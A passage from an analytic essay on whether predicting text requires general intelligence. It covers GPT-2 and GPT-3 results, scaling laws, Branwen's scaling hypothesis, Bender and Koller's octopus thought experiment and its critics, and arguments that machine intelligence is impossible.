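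Some of the weak scores are still informative. Without "TL;DR:", the summary score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so a few characters of text were enough to make the model summarize. The translation score surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed non-English pages, which left about 500 times less French text than earlier systems had used. On factual questions, the smallest model, with 117 million parameters, got no more than 1 percent right, while the largest got 4.1 percent, 5.3 times as many as the smallest. Alec Radford answered 100 of the questions himself and counted 17 correct, though a footnote in the paper puts the number at 14. The largest model's score is closer to his than to a search system's, but one person is a weak baseline.

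"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" examined whether GPT-2 had memorized the tests. On average, 3.2 percent of the eight-word sequences in the test sets also occurred in GPT-2's training text, compared with 5.9 percent in the test sets' own training data. On the task of predicting a passage's last word, dropping every example with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. Memorization helped a little, but it doesn't explain the results.

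OpenAI also tested GPT-2 on enwik8, the first file used for the Hutter Prize. GPT-2 needed 0.93 bits per byte, while the best prize program of the time needed 1.22. GPT-2 was far too large to enter the contest, but its score was far below the "AI threshold" of 2007. It still could not translate French sentences properly and answered 95 percent of simple factual questions incorrectly, so a good score on encyclopedia text is evidently weak evidence of other abilities.

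Radford and colleagues similarly considered the results promising as research but "far from use-able" in practice, and thought GPT-2 undoubtedly did no better than chance on many tasks. They expected further improvement because performance rose fairly steadily with the number of parameters across the four model sizes they trained, and even the largest model was still too small to fit its training text well.

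### The 2019 debate on general intelligence

The most discussed case for seeing more in GPT-2 came from Scott Alexander's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. He examined a battle scene that GPT-2 had written in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*. Characters appeared and vanished for no reason, and the text was inconsistent about whether there were one or two Rings. Alexander compared the scene to a dream and argued that the two are alike because the brain is also a prediction machine. When people read "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to", they fill in the last word before they consciously notice a question. He granted that saying the brain only predicts would be an exaggeration, but he thought prediction was a very general method. He also held that modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world, which is the hardness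 claim.

A machine learning researcher wrote to Scott Alexander that GPT-2 was still only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet and returns a slurry. Alexander answered the next day in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, which the SSC Podcast (2019) also carried. He imagined a series of increasingly careful plagiarists working from a sentence about mitochondria. The first copies it word for word, the next changes a few words, and another changes the sentence structure. The last understands the idea well enough to put it in any words they like, which nobody calls plagiarism. On this view, people also blend what they have read and experienced, and GPT-2 differs only in blending less finely, because it is less powerful than a brain.

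The argument undermines the assumption that statistics and understanding must differ in kind, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was on the path from one to the other. A program could keep getting better at changing words and sentence structure without getting closer to grasping the idea, and the examples differ in the respect under dispute. The evidence in Alexander's favor was the trend across model sizes, which spanned only about a 13-fold range in parameters.

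Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, examined why GPT-2's text had seemed so impressive by closely reading OpenAI's showcase sample, a news story about the discovery of unicorns. The animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and the story attributes their origin to a meeting between a human and a unicorn. Readers who skim tend to miss such contradictions. One possible explanation, expressed in her title, is that people often process text as shallowly as GPT-2 produced it. Another is that readers build a consistent picture from an inconsistent text, much as they overlook a repeated "the", so the coherence comes from the reader rather than the model. Under either explanation, a fluent sample is weak evidence about the model.

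Some participants in a forum discussion, *Implications of GPT-2*, treated the model as a possible route to the machine that Mahoney had described. One suggested having a stronger successor converse with a human judge in a Turing test. If it passed, people could use it to simulate groups of AI safety researchers working on the problem. Here the claim served as a reason for optimism about safety, since a system that imitates people would not automatically pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. Someone replied that they saw no progress in GPT-2 towards strong versions of the Turing test. For GPT-2 itself, the results on factual questions support that reply, because a judge who chose the questions would have exposed it within minutes.

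In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the enthusiasm, and mentioned Alexander's piece, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. He agreed that GPT-2's sentences often look as if people had written them. But he considered the model a nearly ideal test of empiricism, the view that a mind can learn what it needs from experience alone, because its designers had given it enormous amounts of data and no prior knowledge of space, time or objects. In his view, if GPT-2 still made elementary mistakes, they would count against the whole approach.

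The test is less decisive for the learnability claim. GPT-2's mistakes show that 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of text were not enough, but a supporter could always ask for a larger model, just as supporters of the Hutter Prize could always lower the threshold. The difference was that OpenAI could train the larger model, which was already the obvious next experiment.

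## GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis, 2020

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published formulas that predict how well a language model will predict text, given its size, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training. In May, the company announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Before 2020, the learnability claim had rested on arguments and a few suggestive results. Its supporters now had a trend they could extrapolate, and some adopted the scaling hypothesis, the view that neural networks will reach general intelligence through more parameters, data and computation, with no new principle.

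### How the score improves with size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They considered language a natural place to study AI because people can express and test most reasoning tasks in it, and the claim that language modeling is AI-complete starts from the same premise. They measured loss as cross-entropy on text the models had not seen, in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

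The loss L fell along a smooth curve as the number of parameters N grew:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The large constant has no deeper meaning, since it depends on how the text is split into tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3 nats per token. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Similar formulas describe the effect of more training text and more computing power, as long as nothing else limits the model's performance.

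These exponents are small, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, 1,500 times as much text or a million times as much computing power. But Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the curves at the largest scales they tested, and the shape of the network mattered little. A laboratory could therefore estimate a model's loss before training it, which nobody could do when Sutskever, Martens and Hinton speculated about larger networks in 2011.

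The curves predict a model's loss but not what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss improves performance on useful tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, which looks smooth in aggregate but does not reveal the particular inventions behind it.

The curves also do not follow from a theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as fits that hold over a limited range, with slopes that differ between experiments, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. Extending the curves far beyond the measured sizes therefore assumes that a pattern nobody can fully explain will continue.

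### Where the curve has to flatten

The formula above can't hold for arbitrarily large models, because the loss it gives approaches zero as the model grows, and no model's loss can fall below the entropy of the text. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out, and a conflict between their own formulas gave them a hint of where the limit might be.

To train models most efficiently, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most additional computing power for larger models and little of it for more text. The amount of text then grows so slowly that it eventually limits performance. The formulas for text and computing power cross at around a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and beyond that the formula for text predicts the higher loss. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at the crossing point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language, so that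 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the entropy of natural language.

Kaplan and colleagues' tokens averaged 4.3 characters, so 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower bound of 0.6. The agreement may be luck, since they warned that their numbers for the crossing could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also placed the crossing many orders of magnitude away, at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). A few months later, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about a third of that amount.

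Hoffmann and colleagues revised the formulas in 2022 and built the limit in. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, their loss has three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal model, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the error from having only N parameters, and the third is the error from training on only D tokens. The hardness claim is about what a model must be able to do to reach E.

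Kaplan and colleagues also explained why a small improvement might matter a great deal. Adding a string of random tokens to every text would raise the loss by a fixed amount that no model could remove, without making any model worse. The meaningful quantity is therefore how far the loss is above the lowest achievable value. If that minimum is 1.6 nats, a model that improves from 1.8 to 1.7 lowers its loss by only 6 percent but removes half of its avoidable loss.

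### Learning a task from the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3 to test whether a lower loss brings new abilities. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, they trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. (Tom Brown, the first author, is not the Brown of IBM's trigram model.) The loss stayed close to the predicted curve as computing power increased another hundredfold. To address the objection that the gains might come from "spurious details" of the training text, the researchers tested the models on dozens of tasks.

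The largest model could often pick up a task from examples. A user might type ten English words, each followed by its French translation, and then an eleventh English word on its own. The most probable continuation is the French for the eleventh word. The model's parameters don't change, so the examples affect only this one prediction. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning.

The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-2 on three of the tasks from 2019.

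| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage that requires long context | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Factual questions without documents | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| Questions about a document (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |

Some of the improvement in the last column comes from a clearer question. In the first task, a prompt without examples doesn't show that the next word must end the passage, so the model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence.

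Arithmetic is better evidence that the model had learned a process and not only facts. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80 percent of three-digit additions. The next smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time and harder problems less than 10 percent of the time. When Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, they found only 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a digit, which suggests it was calculating the sums, with errors, rather than recalling them.

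GPT-3's addition was unreliable. Its accuracy fell to about 25 percent with four-digit numbers and 10 percent with five-digit numbers, while a person who knows the method can add numbers of any length. Part of the problem was how numbers were split into tokens, since users found that writing them with commas markedly improved five-digit addition.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the prompt or recognized tasks it had seen in training. The strongest evidence for learning is its performance at restoring words that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between every two letters, a task few web pages demonstrate. GPT-3 succeeded about 8 percent of the time without examples and 67 percent with them. But its ability to translate must come from the training text, because a handful of examples can't teach a vocabulary.

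In another experiment, about 80 people tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by journalists. They were right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. This was a weak form of the Turing test, because the participants judged finished articles and couldn't ask questions. Questions would have helped them, because GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

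### Branwen's case for learnability

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3 and later expanded, gives the fullest argument that training will in practice produce intelligence. His position, which he calls the "pretraining thesis", combines the hardness claim with the learnability claim. The essay doesn't use the term "AI-complete".

Branwen observes that what people write depends on logic, cause and effect, history and the behavior of objects, even when they don't mention any of these. A model that learns to predict text picks up the easy regularities first, and after that further improvement has to come from the harder ones. He illustrates this order with rough figures from training small networks that predict one character at a time.

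| Bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plurals, punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genre, and passages that sound human for a few sentences |

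Branwen argues that each improvement in a language model is harder than the last and improves its score less. In his example, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" adds 1 bit of error to a sentence of 74 characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistake. Errors such as calling a dead character alive ten sentences later add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the final small improvements require most of what people call intelligence.

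That explains why understanding would help a model, but a network might still memorize instead. Branwen argues that memorizing eventually becomes harder than learning a general method. There are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000. A network can probably store tens of thousands of these sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so a small network trained on little text will store sums. With more text, the stored sums take up more space than the method would, and the method becomes the easiest way to predict well. He makes the same argument about few-shot learning, because the web contains so many small tasks that a large network does better by learning how to pick up a task than by learning each one separately.

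GPT-3's sudden success at arithmetic between 13 and 175 billion parameters fits this account. But Branwen developed the account after seeing the result, and he acknowledges that he knows of nobody who predicted in numbers when such abilities would appear. The account also gives no way to predict how large a model must be before it stops memorizing a particular skill.

He distinguishes a strong and a weak scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, which he attributes to OpenAI, researchers need only one architecture that scales well, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as it grows. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, though they can then scale up each one.

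### His doubts and the human yardstick

Branwen had not always believed the thesis. He found it logically impeccable but compared it to a magic trick, in which some information theory and a human benchmark produce intelligence out of nowhere. AIXI also solves AI in theory, but no computer can run it. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or a network might have spent all its capacity on facts and style without learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3's loss kept following the curve and because the model had abilities that nobody had designed.

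This is good evidence against the view that larger models would immediately stop improving. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the path, since each of his doubts could still prove correct at a larger size.

Branwen used a measure from the compression tradition, bits per character, to judge how far models had to go. He quotes a 2011 paper in which Collobert and colleagues compared Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits with Teahan and Cleary's score of 1.46. They asked whether a machine could learn grammar and the nature of the world from the 0.2 bits that separate people from simple models, evidently taking Shannon's upper bound as the human score. Branwen puts people at about 0.7 bits, near the lower bound, which leaves a gap of more than 0.4 bits that he says contains everything models fail to understand. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on which end of Shannon's range a writer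 chooses.

GPT-3's loss was probably about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, not half as Branwen says. Branwen compares a loss of 3.3 for GPT-2 with an estimated 1.73 for GPT-3, but the first is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which is in nats, gives nearly the same number as Branwen's estimate for GPT-3's computing power. Converted to bits, GPT-3's loss is about 2.5 per token.

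At 4.3 characters per token, 2.5 bits per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character, below the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people. He had asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that scored below 0.7 and predicted every text as well as a person. GPT-3 roughly met the first condition but was far from meeting the second. Either people would score well below 0.7 on web pages, much of which is repetitive, or a score at that level doesn't require human understanding. The conversion is too rough to settle which, but it shows that a human score on one kind of text is a poor guide to human scores on another.

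### The same essay as a warning

Branwen treats the scaling hypothesis as alarming. GPT-3 was expensive for a machine learning project but cheap by the standards of governments and large companies, and training it took only about twice as much computing power as training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Anyone with enough money and conviction could build something much larger. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it, so its owner could run thousands of copies on the hardware used for training.

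Branwen's other reason for alarm is that nobody knew which abilities a given drop in loss would bring. Researchers who can't predict when a model will learn to add can't predict when it will learn something dangerous. He therefore gives little weight to experts who said there was nothing to worry about. He argues that they would have said the same whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true, and compares their reassurances to a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to lose sleep over the atomic bomb.

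This is a fair test of whether a statement counts as evidence, and it applies to enthusiasts too. By Branwen's own account, OpenAI had bet on the scaling hypothesis and needed outside investment to pursue it, so the company also had reasons to sound confident whether or not the hypothesis was true.

In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research plans, much less start an arms race, which proved too pessimistic. He also asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build models a hundred times larger, trained on images and video as well as text and combined with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The essay includes a reply to that question dated October 2025: "Roughly, yes."

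### A human-level model at $200 a page

Writers on AI risk began to use the scaling hypothesis as a premise for planning. In a 2020 online discussion, a participant asked how the world would change if a future GPT-6 were as capable as a person but cost $200 per page it wrote. Under the scaling laws, a model large enough to reach human level might be very expensive to run. The questioner expected better algorithms and hardware to cut the price by orders of magnitude within a few years, and suspected that the world would change drastically even before then.

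In one scenario from the discussion, someone might retrain the model after pretraining, using reinforcement learning to make it give good advice or persuade people, and so bring out intelligence it had not shown while only continuing other people's text. The scenario assumes that a good predictor has more ability than its ordinary output shows, which is close to the ceiling claim.

The questioner's description of human level included predicting random internet text better than the best humans. Another participant rejected this measure because a model might beat people just by being better at low-level regularities, such as whether a writer prefers "that's" to "that is", and existing models might already do so. Suppose a model saves 30 bits on a page by tracking the writer's spelling, punctuation and contractions more closely than a reader would, but loses 10 bits because it doesn't follow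 the argument. It predicts the page 20 bits better than the reader despite understanding it less. The participant proposed instead to define the system by its ability to do any task that people can perform by writing text.

One reply was that the measure works in practice, because models acquire their abilities by training on it. But improving a model's predictions may teach it to reason even if the point at which it overtakes people has no special importance. Another reply was that GPT-3 still had about twice the error of a person, an estimate made by Branwen. From it he calculated that matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power and cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices.

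The critic found the estimate's figure for human prediction unconvincing. Part of it came from an experiment in which judges labeled sentences as clearly human or clearly unhuman, and the researchers derived a human prediction score from the ratio. If the judges had never mistaken a human sentence for a machine's, the method would have implied that people can predict a page of text perfectly. Other evidence came from a test of guessing a passage's last word, but its designers had kept only passages that people found easy. The critic still thought this test more relevant to safety than average prediction, since a model can't do well on it just by learning punctuation and spelling habits.

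The term "human-level" was also a problem. Several participants doubted that any model would ever be at roughly human level in everything. They expected a system with no serious weakness left to be far better than people at something important. A planner could then learn little about the risk from a single human score.

### The GPT-3 authors' own doubts

Brown and colleagues were more cautious about pure prediction than many of their readers. They wrote that scaling up any model of this kind would likely run into the limits of the pretraining objective, and might already be doing so.

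Their first reason was that training counts every token equally. In a leaflet about a drug, failing to predict the dose and failing to predict an unusual synonym add the same amount to the loss if the model gave the correct words the same probability, although only the mistake about the dose could harm a patient. This wouldn't matter for a model at the lowest possible loss, which would make no avoidable errors of either kind, as the GPT-2 researchers had argued for translation. It matters for every real model, because none reaches that minimum.

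Branwen answers that training eventually corrects the errors on common, easy tokens, leaving those on the important ones. GPT-3's arithmetic gives him some support, since the model learned to do sums even though they make up a tiny part of web text. But that took 175 billion parameters, and a method that gave more weight to important tokens might have needed fewer. Brown and colleagues cited researchers who got better results by concentrating a model's training on names of people, places and things.

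"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, questioned whether prediction is the right description of what a useful system does. An assistant that books a journey has to pursue a goal, while a user of GPT-3 can only write a text whose likely continuation happens to be helpful. The paper suggested learning the training goal from human judgments, or adding reinforcement learning after pretraining. Branwen expected something similar. He called GPT-3 "a big part" of the picture but not all of it, and imagined a large predictor at the center of a system that also plans and learns from rewards. The two sides disagreed here about how much prediction would contribute, but neither expected a plain text predictor to be the finished product.

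Another weakness of GPT-3 was that it needed far more text than a person does to learn to predict language. It trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words, which is at least 380 times as many as a 30-year-old has heard by Teahan and Cleary's highest estimate. Brown and colleagues suggested that contact with the physical world might supply some of the missing information. Supporters of the learnability claim can accept this weakness, because their claim is about whether learning from text is possible, however much text it takes.

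The last objection, that GPT-3 lacked much of the context people bring to what they read because it had no experience of anything except text, is harder to accept. Brown and colleagues raised it themselves and proposed adding images to teach the model more about the world. GPT-3's difficulty with whether cheese melts in a fridge is the kind of mistake one would expect from a model trained only on text, although it did well on at least one published test of everyday physics. Mahoney had dealt with the problem by restricting his claim to knowledge that a person can acquire verbally. Bender and Koller, who devised the octopus test in 2020, denied that a system trained only on text could learn what words mean.

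## The octopus test and the argument that text is not enough, 2020 to 2026

In July 2020, weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the linguists Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University published the best-known argument against learning language from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they wrote that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning" (Bender and Koller, 2020). They accepted that holding a human conversation takes understanding, but denied that a program could acquire that understanding from any amount of text.

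### Two islands and a cable

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other using telegraphs and an underwater cable that earlier visitors left behind. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't see either island, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time he learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

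Small talk goes well. Messages about daily life on an island are mostly social, and a reply only has to fit what came before.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he couldn't build it even if he had the materials. But he has noticed that these words occur in much the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and that B used to praise messages of that kind. He answers "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this is because she supplies the meaning herself, assuming that whoever writes English sentences means something by them.

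Finally an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O has seen nothing like this message and can't connect its words to objects, so his reply is useless. Bender and Koller remark that he would fail the Turing test here if the bear didn't eat A before she noticed.

### What the octopus lacks

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

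M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to achieve by speaking. M is the set of all pairs (e, i) where someone can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.

A listener works out what a speaker intends in two steps. The listener first recovers the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever says it. "It's cold in here" conventionally means that the temperature is low. A second relation, C, links expressions to their conventional meanings. The listener then uses knowledge of the situation to infer that the speaker wants the window closed.

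A language model's training text contains only expressions, while M and C pair expressions with communicative intents and conventional meanings. Learning either from the text would be like learning a two-column table after someone has deleted the second column. More text only adds rows, so Bender and Koller consider the quantity irrelevant. Memorizing replies wouldn't help either, because people constantly have new things to say.

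Bender and Koller also point to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone looking at the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, since GPT-3 trained on hundreds of times more words than any child hears.

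### Hard, but not learnable

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers Chinese questions perfectly by following rules in books, without knowing any Chinese. Searle's argument assumes that perfect replies are possible without understanding. Bender and Koller don't accept that assumption for a system trained only on form. They argue that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it can't connect its sentences to the world.

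They therefore accept the hardness claim, at least for language understanding, but reject the learnability claim. Mahoney would have agreed that a perfect predictor of conversation passes the Turing test, but he left open whether a program could become one by learning from text.

Bender and Koller were prepared to drop their commitment to hardness in one case. Researchers had begun building translation programs from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller conceded that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender can draw the same inference about any task that a text-trained model masters, which makes the thesis difficult to refute one task at a time.

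### The bear and the sum

Bender and Koller tested their own prompts on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They asked what someone with only sticks should do about a bear and took the first five random answers. One advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. Another consisted of "#YouCanDoIt", followed by a news report about a bear. For "Three plus five equals", the model answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum and said they would argue the same of any pure language model.

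That prediction was already failing when the paper appeared, since GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers. Gwern Branwen also ran several of the paper's prompts through GPT-3. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a long reply to Bender and Koller, reports that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

Michael thought this missed the point. The bear was meant to illustrate how people deal with something new, by anticipating what will happen and inventing a solution. Roughly recalling the National Park Service's advice on bears takes little of that ability. Branwen also had to design the prompt carefully, which A would not have done while running from a bear.

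But Michael found GPT-2's failures no more conclusive. The octopus learns to predict B's replies and then has to produce them. GPT-2 instead learned to continue web pages, and a web page could plausibly contain a story in which a character says that three plus five is seven. People also tend to write about what is unusual, so "pigs fly" may be more common than "pigs walk". A model can therefore predict text well and still produce false statements, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

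The sum was also easier to learn from text than the bear question, because a written sum contains everything needed to check it, while a sentence about sticks leaves out most of what a person knows from holding one. GPT-3's arithmetic refutes the specific prediction, but it doesn't show that a model could answer the bear question.

Today's chat assistants are a less direct test of the thesis, even when they answer both questions well, because developers also train them on people's judgments of their answers and often on images. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from such data, so a good answer wouldn't show that text alone was enough.

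### How much is missing

Michael's main reply concerns grounding, which means connecting words to things outside language. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every color word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. He doesn't know what any of the scales measure. He then comes ashore, and A shows him what light, warm and saturated colors look like. He can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it to him. Michael says the octopus learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

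In the online discussion of the paper, Bender agreed that language has a great deal of structure and that a learner with a "toe hold" could, in principle, get a long way with it. The dispute is then about how many examples a learner needs to ground a whole vocabulary. If a few are enough, the octopus had already learned most of what he needed.

Some text may itself provide grounding. Bender and Koller had imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In their view, it could never learn to run a program, because it would see no inputs or outputs. But programmers also publish tests of their code, such as a line asserting that add(2, 3) equals 5. To predict the 5, a model has to work out what the function does. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests, but said that its developers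 would first have to equip it to recognize them, which amounts to partial grounding. Michael replied that the learner only has to notice that the number at the end depends on the function and its input, which is the kind of regularity that training finds anyway.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* studies this case mathematically. It shows that assertions in a text, which give indirect clues to meaning as the Java tests do, allow a system to reproduce relations such as two expressions having the same meaning, provided that each expression in the language has the same value wherever it occurs. If the value can change with the context, the task can become impossible for any program. English has many such expressions, including "here" and "the other one", but the impossibility result concerns only the hardest languages of this type, and nobody has shown that English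 is one of them.

Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to early astronomers in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, teaching material for a University of Toronto course. The astronomers could only watch lights move across the sky, but they still arrived at correct theories, partly by preferring simple ones. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest world that would produce the messages. It might also notice that certain words become frequent when the tide changes, though it would then be observing the world as well as text.

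This is an informal version of Solomonoff's method, and the mathematics partly supports it. If a computer could in principle simulate whatever produces the messages, the total error of Solomonoff's predictions stays finite however long the messages continue, so an ideal octopus would make fewer and fewer mistakes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is right, and the octopus could still get the message about the bear wrong. Also, no real learner can carry out the method.

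More recent evidence comes from comparing models of text with models of images. Both represent a concept as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map the embeddings of words onto those of images precisely enough that the words alone retrieve the right visual concepts. This fits Michael's example of the colors, since text seems to give a model much of the structure that pictures do. The result doesn't show that a text-only model has made the connection itself. If researchers fit the map using matched pairs of words and pictures, those pairs are a toehold too.

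### What counts as meaning

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which generally warns against exaggerating the failures of language models, calls Bender and Koller's proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, a system exposed only to language can't have it, almost by definition.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended a different definition of meaning in 2022, arguing that much of a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. Someone who understands "aunt" knows that an aunt is a parent's sister, that she has a niece or nephew, and that she may be younger than either. Pointing at an aunt would teach none of this. People also understand words such as "prime number" and "unicorn", which refer to nothing anyone can point at. Text shows in detail how words are related, so a model could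 learn this kind of meaning from it. Their view is one side of what Mitchell and Krakauer call a heated debate in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022).

Bender and Koller had answered a simpler version of this reply in their paper. They called similarity between words only a weak reflection of meaning, and said that a network's internal representations aren't enough to build a coconut catapult. But relations can be much richer than similarity. An octopus that had worked out that ropes stretch, sticks are rigid and bears avoid loud noises could give A useful advice without having seen any of them. Whether models learn relations that detailed is a question for experiments rather than one a definition of meaning can settle.

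In a 2020 blog post, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts asked whether language models could achieve understanding. In a later interview, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, he said there was a lot of evidence that models learn a mapping from linguistic forms to concepts that people would recognize. He took this to mean that they are "on the road to true understanding" and expected their behavior to become more systematic. He did not expect it to become more trustworthy, since people understand meaning too and aren't always trustworthy.

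Michael's conclusion was closer to Bender and Koller's than his criticisms suggest. Text contains what people commonly report, believe and teach, which overlaps with what is true but isn't identical to it. He saw no reason to think that a model trained on text gives true statements a special status, so whoever uses the model has to supply the notion of a fact. Mahoney's ideal machine has the same problem, because it would copy people's mistakes.

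### Hardness as a reason for impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith went further and argued that no machine of any kind will match human intelligence. Their book first came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes. The core argument is unchanged in the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). It runs as follows:

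- Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and the nerves connected to it.
- To engineer a machine with such intelligence, people need a mathematical model that predicts how this system behaves.
- Mathematics can't provide such a model for any complex system.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the statement that "mastery of language" is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. This is the idea of AI-completeness, and Landgrebe and Smith's book uses it to argue that machines will never have general intelligence. In their view, no machine will master language because "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

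Mahoney's argument depended on a probability distribution P(s), the probability that people produce a text s. Landgrebe and Smith hold that past conversations, unlike past throws of a die, are not a fair sample of future ones, because what people say depends on intentions and circumstances that keep changing. Their objection is a real problem for perfect prediction, but it doesn't show how far an imperfect predictor would fall short.

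William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, makes two main objections. First, the book repeatedly says that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model complex systems, which leaves room for mathematics that nobody has invented yet. Second, its survey of existing tools is incomplete. It lists three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more.

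He also argues that a machine doesn't need a perfect model of the brain. It could use other means to do what people do, and it only has to come within the range of human ability. People hold conversations without accurately predicting what the other person will say.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require perfection. They say nobody can model a complex system such as a mind at any level of exactness, not even the mind of a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem while looking for food.

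Language models pose a problem for the book's second premise. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had a theory that predicts how people talk, but training produced a function that predicts text fairly well, and its builders didn't need to model a brain first. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument to ChatGPT and similar models. They argue that ChatGPT is narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts on matters that its training text covers. GPT-3's success at restoring garbled words, a task rare on the web, is a small counterexample, though this skill falls far short of coping with any situation a person might meet.

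### A proof about the wrong problem

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a formal proof in 2024. They concluded that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from examples. The proof depends on an unproven but widely believed assumption from complexity theory, that some problems in NP have no fast solution.

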